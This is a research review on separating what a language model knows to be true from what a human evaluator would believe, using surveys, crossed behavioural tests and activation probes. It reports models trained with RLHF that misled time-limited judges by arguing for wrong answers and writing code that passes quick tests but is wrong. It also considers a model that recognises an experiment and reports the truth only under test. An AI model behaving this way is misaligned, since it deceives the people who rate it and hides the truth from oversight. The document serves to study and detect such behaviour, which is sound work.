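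A person's labels cannot separate what is true from what that person believes. In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, can check every step of a formal proof, so the truth label does not rest on anyone's opinion of the argument. For example, an evaluator who tries the first 20 values of n, starting from 0, will probably believe that n² + n + 41 is always prime. The formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

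Famous examples like this one are a poor test because models have been trained on text that calls them surprising. The researcher needs new ones. Most evaluators have no belief about harder theorems. The proof assistant also certifies only the formal statement, so a person still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the English sentence given to the model.

No source of test cases is good enough alone. Hidden evidence and surveyed misconceptions complement each other well, because hidden-evidence cases control the wording and surveyed misconceptions are mistakes that people really make. A probe trained on one that still works on the other is less likely to be relying on a flaw in either.

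### Labelling what the evaluator believes

The most direct method is to ask people what they believe. Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger (2024), in *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?*, chose 50 questions from TruthfulQA that they thought would divide opinion and turned them into yes/no questions. They had 151 people in Germany rate their belief about each on a five-point scale, and added five attention checks. Each person received £1.50, so belief ratings like these are affordable to collect.

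Velutharambath and colleagues were studying deception and wanted people to argue for statements that some of them would not believe. They therefore kept the 30 statements that divided people most, of which 12 were true and 18 false. Their score for how one-sided opinion is on a statement is

S = [0.8 × (n₅ − n₁) + 0.2 × (n₄ + n₅ − n₁ − n₂)] / N,

where N people answered and nₖ of them chose point k on the scale. If opinions balance, the score is 0, and if everyone chooses the same end of the scale, it is 1 or −1. Suppose 100 people answer, with 60 choosing 5, 15 choosing 4, 10 choosing 3, 5 choosing 2 and 10 choosing 1. The score is (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 60) / 100 = 0.52.

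A test for the evaluator's belief needs the opposite selection, because "the evaluator's belief" has no clear value when people are evenly split on a statement. Good diverging cases are statements that most people get wrong, with scores far from 0 on the wrong side of the truth.

Survey labels seem reasonably stable between groups. When Velutharambath and colleagues asked the people who wrote the arguments what they believed, the answers differed significantly from the first survey on only three of the 30 statements. But they had only about 34 answers per statement from this second group, too few to detect moderate differences.

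Researchers can also create mistaken beliefs by limiting what judges can do. They might give one group of judges the full evidence and unlimited time, and give another group part of the evidence and two minutes. The second group's verdicts are the belief labels, whether or not they are correct. In work by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, cited by Lang and Forré, language models misled people with limited time or competence into thinking that the models had done better on question answering and programming than they actually had. The judges work under conditions like those in which people rate AI output, but their labels apply only to those conditions, as the participant with internet access showed on TruthfulQA.

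Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model the evaluator using a list of features the evaluator cares about. The vector λ(ξ) records how strongly each feature is present in a piece of AI behaviour ξ. The vector ε(o) records how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present, given an observation o. The vectors can differ even when the evaluator sees everything, as with a proof that is too hard to check.

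In one of their examples, the behaviour is a block of code and the features are a security vulnerability, a syntax error, simplicity and validity. If a valid block has a vulnerability that the evaluator misses, then

λ = (1, 0, 0, 1) and ε = (0, 0, 0, 1).

The evaluator's rating is the sum of the features they believe the block has, each weighted by how much they value it. If validity is worth 2 and a vulnerability is worth −5, the evaluator rates this block 2 because they miss its vulnerability, although by their own values it is worth −3. If they never notice a vulnerability in any of the code, the ratings are equally compatible with an evaluator who likes vulnerabilities. Adding a valid block whose vulnerability they do notice rules this out, because they rate it −3, and subtracting the 2 for validity leaves −5 for the vulnerability.

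Lang and Forré want to recover people's values from their feedback, but λ and ε are also the two labels a test set needs. Recording both for each feature shows that the same block of code can be a diverging case for security and an agreeing case for syntax. The weak point is that someone has to specify ε. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of the features people use, and they suggest adapting a large pretrained model to supply the beliefs. That model should not be the one being tested, or the experiment would partly compare the model with its own guesses. It would also be wise to compare a sample of the formal labels with real people's verdicts.

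### Beliefs a user states and beliefs a model must infer

Writing the evaluator's belief into the prompt is much simpler, for example "I truly believe we only use 10% of our brains." Koopman and Zuccon did this with their myths. Models accepted the most myths when the user claimed to believe them, and generally the fewest when the user claimed to be very sceptical.

However, a model can react to a sentence that states a belief without knowing anything about how people form beliefs. A probe trained on such prompts might only detect the words "I truly believe". A human simulator has the harder task of working out what someone would conclude from the footage, test results or argument in front of them.

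Models can also misread the task when a prompt states a user's belief. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) found that models asked to confirm what a user believes sometimes check whether the claim is true instead. How often this happens depends on the wording, and adding a single instruction made models more accurate on false claims. The errors therefore came largely from confusion about the task and don't show that the models failed to represent the user's belief.

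A test of inferred belief describes what the evaluator knows and can see, without stating what the evaluator thinks, and the model has to infer what the evaluator would conclude. The researcher should first check that the model answers these questions correctly, because a model that can't predict the evaluator's verdict is unlikely to have a useful feature for it. Stated beliefs are useful as a second test. If a probe trained on inferred beliefs also works on stated ones, it probably detects something more general than a phrase in the prompt.

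### Checking what the model itself believes

Suppose a model honestly reports its own beliefs on 100 cases where the truth and the evaluator's belief differ. It knows the truth on 70, shares the evaluator's mistake on 20, and guesses on the other 10, getting half of them right. That makes 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones. Each case has only two possible answers, so the wrong ones all match the evaluator's belief, and the model seems to be simulating the evaluator a quarter of the time. To avoid misinterpreting the results this way, researchers have to find out which answers the model knows.

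Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, needed to do this because they were training probes to detect when a model states something it believes to be false. They count a model as believing a statement if any of three conditions holds:

- The context contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a tool.
- The model is under some pressure to deny it, but affirms it with high probability once the pressure is gone, as long as no other incentive takes the pressure's place.
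- The model performs well on training data where this requires having learned the statement.

Hidden-evidence cases can meet the first condition by design. For general knowledge, Hollinsworth and colleagues give a procedure for meeting the second. They ask a multiple-choice exam question ten times without pressure and keep it only if the model gives the same letter every time. Then they add a hint that pushes the model towards another answer, and run this prompt up to 16 times to collect both an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question. This left between 197 and 601 questions for each model.

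Requiring ten identical answers excludes almost all guesses but still admits some answers that are only moderately stable. A model that picks at random from four options passes about four times in a million. A model that gives its favourite answer 80% of the time passes 11% of the time, and at 90% it passes 35% of the time. The filter checks only for stability, so for a diverging case, the stable answer must also be true. Otherwise, the model may share the evaluator's mistake.

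In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a model's belief from its responses to 16 different prompts about the same case. Repeating one question can't show whether the answer depends on how the researcher asks. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts ask for a probability or a rating, and others ask for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

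They assume that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 responses. Some of the decision prompts imply a threshold τ, the probability above which the model should act. In one version of their method, the chance that the model acts is

logit Pr(act) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), α is a general bias towards acting, and β is how sharply the model's decisions follow its belief. With α = 0, β = 3 and a threshold of one third, a belief of 0.5 gives an 8 in 9 chance of acting, and a belief of 0.2 gives 1 in 9. Smolin and Wilder estimate z from some of the responses and then predict the rest. If the prediction fails, no single belief explains what the model does.

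For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Asking these models directly for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of using all the other responses, so researchers can often just ask. Weaker models were less coherent. Their decisions changed when the same choice appeared as a bet instead of a threshold, so a single question is a poor guide to what they believe.

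A model's belief can also change between runs. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several separate times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. A model may therefore hold different beliefs in different conversations, so researchers should check its belief under conditions close to those of the main test.

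Both methods share a weakness of the MASK benchmark. A model that always simulates the evaluator can also answer consistently when it is not under pressure. Its responses to 16 prompts could agree because they all come from the same simulated person. If the researcher keeps only the cases where the truth and the evaluator's belief differ and the model gives the true answer, almost none will remain for this model, just as for a model that knows only what people believe.

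Indirect questions can help show whether a model represents the truth. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studied false facts that researchers had implanted in models. Judges looked for details in a model's answer that would make sense only if the false fact were true. A researcher could similarly ask what the median function returns for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. If a model gives the function's actual, wrong output but reports that the function works, it has information that its report leaves out. The rubric in *Believe It or Not* counts an answer as belief in the truth if it fits the truth and doesn't mention the false version. That standard is too lenient for choosing cases where the truth and the evaluator's belief differ, because a vague answer can fit the truth by accident. If even the model's answers to indirect questions show no sign of the truth, the researcher can't tell whether the model lacks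 the information or is simulating the evaluator, and the case should not count as evidence for either.

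## Testing by behaviour: changing the facts and changing what the evaluator sees

Behavioural tests use only a model's answers, so researchers can run them on commercial models whose activations they cannot read. In the simplest test, they ask the model both what is true and what the evaluator believes. In a more informative test, they change the facts and the evaluator's evidence separately and measure how much each change affects the model's ordinary answer.

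### Asking both questions

The median function from the previous section has a bug that shows up only on lists of even length. The evaluator tests it only on lists of odd length and doesn't read the code. The researcher shows the model the code, the test results and a description of the evaluator, and asks, "Is this function correct?" The researcher also gives the model the same information in a separate conversation and asks, "Would this evaluator think the function is correct?" The conversations are separate so that one answer cannot influence the other.

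| Is it correct? | Would the evaluator think so? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The model can work out both answers |
| No | No | The model noticed the bug and assumed that the evaluator would too |
| Yes | Yes | The model missed the bug, or gave the evaluator's view both times |
| Yes | No | The model misread the code or the questions |

The researcher also needs true claims that the evaluator would disbelieve, such as the claim that a function is correct when it fails a faulty test. When the truth and the evaluator's belief differ, the right answers about each are always opposites, so a model that answers "yes" to everything gets half of the answers right but never both on the same case. The sensible score is therefore the share of these cases with both answers right, which is 25% for a model that guesses each answer at random.

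A high score shows that the model can work out both answers when asked, but not which one it gives when nobody has pointed out the difference. A prompt that describes the evaluator's blind spot strongly hints that the model should look for a bug. If the evaluator just asks "Does this work?", the same model might still give the answer the evaluator would have reached on their own.

### How well models separate facts from other people's beliefs

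*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can tell facts, beliefs and knowledge apart. Its benchmark, KaBLE, has 13,000 questions. Some ask whether a statement is true. In others, a user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", and the right answer is "yes" whether or not X is true. Others attribute the belief to a third person, such as Mary.

In 2025 the team published results for 24 models. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release about that paper, separates models released before GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, from GPT-4o and later ones:

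| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in judging true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in judging false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop in recognising a user's belief when it is false | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop in recognising a third person's belief when it is false | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The last row matters most here because the evaluator in the two-question test is usually a third person. The newer models had almost no trouble with third persons' false beliefs. They had trouble mainly with the user's own false beliefs, which they tended to correct. Some of the "newer" models are more than two years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

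Models' trouble with users' beliefs also depends heavily on wording. Quang Minh Nguyen and Luis Frentzen Salim tested ten open-weight models on 1,000 KaBLE statements, half of them false, for *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They asked "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" and then replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. With "believe", the models were on average 28 percentage points more accurate when X was true. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate when X was false. The five largest models had high accuracy on false claims when the user claimed to be up to 80% confident, but their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points when the user claimed to be 100% confident.

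The models' written reasoning suggests that they often answered wrongly when X was false because they were checking whether X was true, which nobody had asked them to do. Another language model sorted 9,000 samples of this reasoning by strategy and found such fact-checking in 43% of them. When X was false, the samples with fact-checking ended in the right answer 25% of the time, against 76% for the rest. Nguyen and Salim then added a sentence telling the models that their job was not fact-checking, and average accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81% for "believe" and three similar expressions. Telling the models to check facts instead lowered it from 48% to 37%.

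However, the right answer to all of these belief questions is "yes", so a model that always agrees would get a perfect score. Nguyen and Salim moved "yes" to different places in the list of options, which rules out a preference for the first option but not for the word "yes". Telling a model not to check facts might just make it more likely to agree. In a different experiment that controlled for this better, they reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the claim while it wrote its answer, and its accuracy on users' false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%. Its accuracy in judging whether false claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%, and it would have fallen much further if the model had just become more likely to answer "yes". But the same change helped the other nine models little or not at all.

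Separate averages also don't show how often a model answers both questions correctly for the same claim. If a model is right about the user's belief on 59% of false claims and right about the truth on 83% of them, it could be right about both on anywhere from 42% to 59% of them. The two-question test should therefore score answers in pairs, include believers who would answer "no", and make clear which question the model has to answer.

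KaBLE also states the belief in the prompt, whereas a human simulator has to infer it. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* tests 41 open-weight models on beliefs that the text only implies through what a character knows. Only 34% of the models were sensitive to the character's knowledge, though larger models were more so. A small model that fails the evaluator question may therefore just be unable to work out what the evaluator would conclude. Wording mattered here too, as both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks..." than after "John looks in the...".

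### Varying the facts and the evidence independently

The researcher changes one thing at a time to find out what drives a model's ordinary answers. This is easy with the median function. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the correct version returns 2.5, and the buggy version returns 3, the later of the two middle elements. Only the correct version passes if the visible test expects 2.5, and only the buggy version passes if the test mistakenly expects 3. The two functions and two tests give all four combinations of correct or buggy code with a passing or failing result.

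The researcher then takes these steps:

1. Collect many such functions, each in a correct and a wrong version.
2. Show the model the code and the word "pass" or "fail", which is also what the evaluator sees. Leave out the test itself, because a visible mistake in it would mark the diverging cases.
3. Ask whether the code is correct, in the same words each time and without mentioning any difference between truth and belief.
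4. Record the probability of "this code is correct", either from the model's output probabilities or from repeated answers.
5. Average the probabilities within each combination.

Suppose the averages are these:

| | Visible tests pass | Visible tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| Code is correct | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Code is wrong | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The effect of the truth is how much the probability rises when the code changes from wrong to correct while the test result stays the same. It is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 when the tests pass and 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 when they fail, an average of 0.575. The effect of the visible evidence is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 for correct code and 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 for wrong code, an average of 0.275.

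A pure direct reporter that accurately represents which functions work would give 1 throughout the top row and 0 throughout the bottom row, so its truth effect is 1 and its evidence effect is 0. A pure human simulator whose evaluator trusts the tests would give 1 throughout the left column and 0 throughout the right, so its truth effect is 0 and its evidence effect is 1. The model in the example is closer to the direct reporter, but the test results clearly influence its answers.

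Adding and subtracting the two effects shows what each kind of case contributes:

truth effect + evidence effect = 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85

truth effect − evidence effect = 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30

The sum of the two effects depends only on the agreeing cases, and it is 1 for both pure reporters. The difference between the effects is 1 for the direct reporter and −1 for the human simulator. Because this difference depends only on the diverging cases, a researcher can't tell from agreeing cases which effect is larger, however many they collect.

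With 100 different functions in each cell and one yes-or-no answer per function, the 95% margin of error on either effect is about ±0.08. That is precise enough to show that both effects in the example are real. Using the same functions in all four cells usually narrows the margin, because differences in difficulty between functions then cancel out.

Models that behave very differently can still have similar averages. For example, a model might tell the truth about 57.5% of the functions, give the evaluator's view of another 27.5%, and answer "correct" three quarters of the time on the rest. Its four averages would be 0.96, 0.69, 0.39 and 0.11, almost the same as in the table. This model switches between truth and belief from one function to another rather than blending them on any single function, perhaps because it falls back on the test results when the code is long. Looking at the four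 answers for each function separately would reveal the switching.

### When the evidence also informs the model

An evidence effect is easy to mistake for human simulation because what the evaluator sees is usually evidence for the model too. A programmer who is unsure about a piece of code is right to become more confident when it passes a test.

In fact, a perfectly honest model could produce nearly the same table. Suppose that from reading the code alone, the model gives the correct functions an 8 in 9 chance of being correct and the wrong ones a 1 in 4 chance. Suppose also that correct functions in general pass visible tests 80% of the time, wrong ones pass 40% of the time, and the model knows this. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the code is correct by 0.8/0.4 = 2, and a failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. For correct functions, the odds go from 8:1 to 16:1 after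 a pass and 8:3 after a failure. For wrong functions, they go from 1:3 to 2:3 or 1:9. As probabilities:

| | Visible tests pass | Visible tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| Code is correct | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Code is wrong | 0.40 | 0.10 |

This model never considers what the evaluator thinks. Its evidence effect of about 0.26 comes entirely from sensible use of the test results.

One remedy is to use the previous section's checks on a model's own belief to keep only the functions it understands. If the model is 99% sure of the right answer before it sees any test result, the same updating gives an evidence effect of only about 0.02. An effect of 0.275 on those functions would need another explanation, which could be human simulation or just that the model trusts tests far more than it should. This remedy also leaves mostly easy functions, and a model that reports the truth about easy code might still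 defer to the evaluator about code it finds hard.

The other remedy is to keep the evidence the same and change the evaluator. The model sees the same wrong function and passing tests, but one prompt describes an evaluator who looks only at test results, and the other describes an expert who reads every line. The evaluator's expertise doesn't affect whether the code works, so a direct reporter should give the same answer to both. A human simulator should answer "correct" to the first evaluator and "wrong" to the expert. The researcher should define "correct" precisely, for example as returning the right output for every valid input. Otherwise an honest model might reasonably assume the expert has a stricter standard in mind.

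A small experiment in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* shows how strongly a description of the evaluator can affect answers when the facts stay the same. Alec Harris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion parameters, to judge users' answers to one-digit addition problems. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and accepting it earned *s*, which represented how much the evaluator liked agreement. During training, *s* varied from 0.5 to 1.5, so accepting a wrong answer sometimes earned more than rejecting it. A label in the prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was.

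After training, Harris and colleagues set the label to zero, lower than any the model had seen. Its false-positive rate, or how often it wrongly accepts the user's answer, was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels and 47.6% for models trained with shuffled labels. The rate also rose when the label described a more suggestible evaluator. The sums were equally easy under every label, so the label must have caused the change. But of nine training runs that differed only in their random seed, six produced models that followed the label and three produced models that kept agreeing with the user. The training also rewarded using the label, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to adjust its reports to the evaluator, but it doesn't show that ordinary models do.

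### Models that misled their judges

Tests with invented evaluators don't show whether normal training pushes models towards what people will believe. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a reward model to predict people's ratings and then training the language model to get high scores from it.

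Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each argument, and 10 students with programming experience ten minutes to judge each program. The judges could consult the passage or run the program on their own tests. The researchers used separate answer keys and full sets of tests to determine whether the answers and programs were correct.

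For the question task, Wen and colleagues tried a general reward model, based on people's preferences between chatbot replies, and a specific one, based on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because judges in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. In all three set-ups, the outputs hardly became more correct, but the judges approved more of them:

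| | Rise in approval, in points | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise is not due to a different mix of mistakes. The judges did not put in less effort either; on programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests.

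The mismatch between the facts and the evidence was clearest in the programs. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a judge wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict people's tests. A simpler explanation is that the model learned from the reward to write programs that handle simple inputs but fail on complicated ones. Such programs will pass most people's quick tests, and a model can learn to write them without representing anything about the people.

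In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on the question-answering results. They examined the code and found that the training run had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passages. A model trained this way can't learn to be right and gets no reward for it, but it can learn to sound convincing. The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other help in checking the arguments.

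They then re-ran the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passages and switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original study had found no improvement. When they put the shortened passages back but kept Llama 3.1, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the difference in accuracy, but the change of model or prompt also mattered.

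In this partial replication, Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human judging or re-run the other two set-ups. For programming, they found that the training run had cut off about a third of the prompts, a less severe problem that may have inflated the result without producing all of it. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and dispute only that this experiment shows how much models mislead people in ordinary training.

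The judges in the 2024 study accepted more wrong outputs, and nothing found since changes that. But the study is weak evidence of human simulation, because on most of the questions the model never had the information it needed and so had no knowledge to withhold when it argued for a wrong answer. A stronger experiment would first check which answers the model knows, then count how often training makes it argue against them.

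### What answers alone cannot settle

Test prompts can look different from ordinary ones, since few real users mention that a test is faulty or that their colleague can't read code. A model that recognises an experiment could report the truth during the experiment and give the evaluator's view everywhere else. Researchers can make this less likely by taking cases from normal use, such as code that passed review and turned out months later to have a bug. They still can't tell from the answers whether the model treated these cases as ordinary.

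Two mechanisms can also give the same answer on every case anyone has tried. A model that reports whether a function works agrees with one that reports whether a thorough expert would approve it, except on code whose flaws no expert or test would find. The researcher has no labels for those cases, so they can't be used to distinguish the two models. The vault example had the same problem with a very diligent viewer.

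Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee an honest model, even for models that would perform optimally under any change in their environment. Selecting models by their test answers has the same problem whenever an honest model and a simulator both get full marks.

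## Testing with probes: reading truth and evaluator belief from activations

Probes can reveal information missing from a model's answers, because the model may encode the truth even when its answers follow the evaluator's belief. The basic test uses two probes on the same activations, one for truth and one for the evaluator's belief. It is easy to train both probes to score well but much harder to show that they read different things.

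### The truth direction

Most of this work uses a logistic probe, which turns a statement's activations *h* into a probability that the statement is true:

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here *w* holds the probe's weights, μ is the average activation over the training statements, and the dot stands for a weighted sum. Training adjusts *w* until the probabilities fit the labels. In the two-number layer of the vault example, suppose *w* = (2, 0) and μ = (0, 0). A theft hidden by a hacked camera has activations (−1, 1), so the probe computes σ(−2) and gives the diamond a 12% chance of being there.

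When *w* separates true statements from false ones, researchers call it a *truth direction*. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for one in Meta's LLaMA-13B. They collected simple statements that were clearly true or false, such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan", and recorded the model's activations at the full stop. When they plotted these activations along the two directions of greatest variation, true and false statements formed separate groups. The probes also worked on new subjects. Those trained only on number comparisons were at least 92% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

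But the directions did not always match. The direction for cities was roughly at right angles to the direction for negated statements about cities, and the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" were nearly opposite. Marks and Tegmark suggest that each narrow dataset contains another property that correlates with truth. For example, Paris and France belong together, which makes "The city of Paris is in France" true but "The city of Paris is not in France" false. Training on statements along with their opposites removes this correlation, and made the probes more accurate on other datasets.

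People believe true negations as readily as other true statements, so a direction found with these datasets could still represent truth, common belief, or a mixture of the two.

A simpler kind of probe shows how large the mixture could be. Marks and Tegmark also computed *w* by subtracting the average activations of false statements from the average of true ones, and this generalised slightly better than logistic regression. Suppose that true statements add a vector *u* to the activations and false ones subtract it, and that believed statements add a vector *v* and disbelieved ones subtract it. In the earlier set of 1,000 statements, where belief matched truth on 900, the evaluator believes 450 of the 500 true statements and 50 of the 500 false ones. The difference between the averages is then 2u + 1.6v, so the "truth" direction contains nearly as much belief as truth. If the set instead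 had 250 statements for each combination of truth and belief, the belief terms would cancel and the difference would be 2u.

### Training and scoring the two probes

1. Build a crossed design with equal numbers in each cell. If possible, fill all four cells within each topic.
2. Run each statement through the model in the same prompt format and record the activations at its final token, at every layer. Language models usually read from left to right, so earlier tokens carry no information about the end of the statement.
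3. Set whole topics aside for testing.
4. Train one probe on the truth labels and another on the belief labels, using the same activations. Choose the layer with the training topics only.
5. On the topics set aside, compute each probe's AUROC against both labels, separately for agreeing and diverging cases.

Holding out topics matters because a probe may otherwise identify a statement's cell from its topic. If every statement about the aether is a believed falsehood, a probe can classify new statements about the aether correctly by recognising the subject. Choosing the layer in advance matters because a large model has dozens of layers, and the best of them will often score well by chance. With 50 disbelieved truths and 50 believed falsehoods, a useless probe's AUROC can fall anywhere from about 0.39 to 0.61, and the best of many layers will often be near the top of that range.

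The layer can also determine what the probe reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs near 0. Probes from the middle layers worked on both. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early probes read surface features, whose connection with truth reverses when a sentence contains "not". Testing only statements without negation would not have revealed this problem.

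Truth also becomes readable later in the network when the model has to work it out. The truth of simple facts was readable in the early and middle layers, but the correctness of arithmetic, or of a claim about how many of five cities are in Germany, became readable only in later ones. Probes transferred badly between easy and hard versions of the same task. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The model often has to work out an evaluator's belief too, from what the evaluator can see, so the best layer for reading truth may be too early for reading belief. Plotting both probes' performance across all layers is safer than comparing them at one.

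The prompt format needs to be the same for both probes because it affects the directions they find. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts were nearly perpendicular to those found without the question. A truth probe trained on bare statements and a belief probe trained on answers to questions could therefore differ for reasons unrelated to truth or belief.

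### Why two good probes can read the same score

Two good probes may both be reading a single blended score, equal to truth plus belief, which gave an AUROC of 0.875 for each in the earlier example. The figure for truth comes from comparing each kind of true statement with each kind of false one:

- A believed truth (1) beats a believed falsehood (0).
- A believed truth (1) beats a disbelieved falsehood (−1).
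- A disbelieved truth (0) ties with a believed falsehood (0), which counts as half a win.
- A disbelieved truth (0) beats a disbelieved falsehood (−1).

On a balanced set, these four comparisons are equally common, so the AUROC for truth is 3.5 / 4 = 0.875. The AUROC for belief is the same, because swapping truth and belief leaves the blended score unchanged.

The diverging cases settle the matter. Pick a random disbelieved truth and a random believed falsehood. The AUROC for truth is the chance that the disbelieved truth scores higher, and the AUROC for belief is the chance that the believed falsehood does. A single score can't do both on the same pair, and a tie counts half towards each, so

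AUROC for truth + AUROC for belief = 1.

This holds for any single score, however the model weighs truth against belief, as long as both probes' outputs rise with the score. If the two AUROCs add up to much more than 1, the probes are not just reading the same score.

There is one loophole. The model might encode truth *minus* belief, a score that is high when a statement is truer than people think. The truth probe could read this score upwards while the belief probe read it downwards, and both would be perfect on the diverging cases. On the agreeing cases they would do no better than chance, because truth and belief cancel out. Checking both kinds of case therefore closes the loophole. Without noise, the results would be:

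| What the probes read | Truth and belief AUROCs, diverging cases | Truth and belief AUROCs, agreeing cases |
|---|---|---|
| Truth plus belief | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Truth minus belief, in opposite directions | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Two separate features | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Researchers should also check that each AUROC is clearly above 0.5. Suppose that on the diverging cases the truth probe gets 0.95 and the belief probe gets 0.35. These add up to 1.3, but a belief probe that reads a noisy copy of the truth probe's score would produce the same numbers.

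Passing this check shows that truth and evaluator belief can be decoded independently. It does not show that the model uses either direction, because the belief probe may be detecting a by-product like the XORs that Marks found.

### Why the angle between the probes is weaker evidence

Researchers often compare the directions of two probes by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A cosine near 0 between a truth probe and a belief probe does not necessarily mean that they read separate features.

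The cosine between two probes' weights counts every activation equally, including those that hardly vary. For example, probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine of −0.92, so they look almost opposite. But if the first activation typically varies by about 1 and the second by only 0.01, the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.995, because the second activation barely affects them.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that this happens in practice. The activations they studied in Llama-3.3-70B had 8,192 dimensions but varied appreciably along fewer than 100. They compared truth probes from different datasets using a cosine that weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which amounts to the correlation between the probes' scores. This weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained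 on one dataset worked on another, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%.

Even probes whose directions are truly at right angles can detect the same property. Ying and colleagues trained a truth probe on all their datasets together, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this several times. The first five directions were at right angles to each other, and each distinguished honest from dishonest statements across the datasets. A truth probe and a belief probe could therefore be at right angles even if both detect one property that the model encodes several times. A large cosine doesn't rule out two features either, because a network can store separate features in overlapping directions.

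### What historical figures believed

Sturgeon and colleagues' study of historical role-play comes closest to a crossed test of this kind. They used 15 characters, ten of them historical figures such as Marie Curie and five generic, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, a language model wrote 120 statements of each kind, including falsehoods the character would have believed and falsehoods on similar topics the character would have rejected. They studied Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, and trained a logistic truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets.

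In Appendix B.10, they ask whether the model represents "what this persona would endorse" and "what is true" as the same thing. They trained a second probe to separate falsehoods the persona believed from those it rejected. It was 95.2% accurate, and its cosine with the truth probe was −0.003. Two random directions would typically have a cosine within about 0.023 of zero. Belief also made almost no difference to the truth probe's average score on false statements, which was −1.10 for believed falsehoods and −0.97 for rejected ones, compared with +0.41 for truths the persona accepted.

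The averages are better evidence than the cosine, for the reasons above, but they cover only three of the four cells. The second probe was trained only on falsehoods, and the appendix does not report how it ranks truths that the character rejected. The two probes' AUROCs on the diverging cases, which would settle the question, are therefore missing. A separate comparison at layer 30 of Llama found no significant difference between the truth scores of accepted and rejected truths. However, Sturgeon and colleagues report that at around this layer their probe could no longer separate true statements from false ones once the statements were in chat format.

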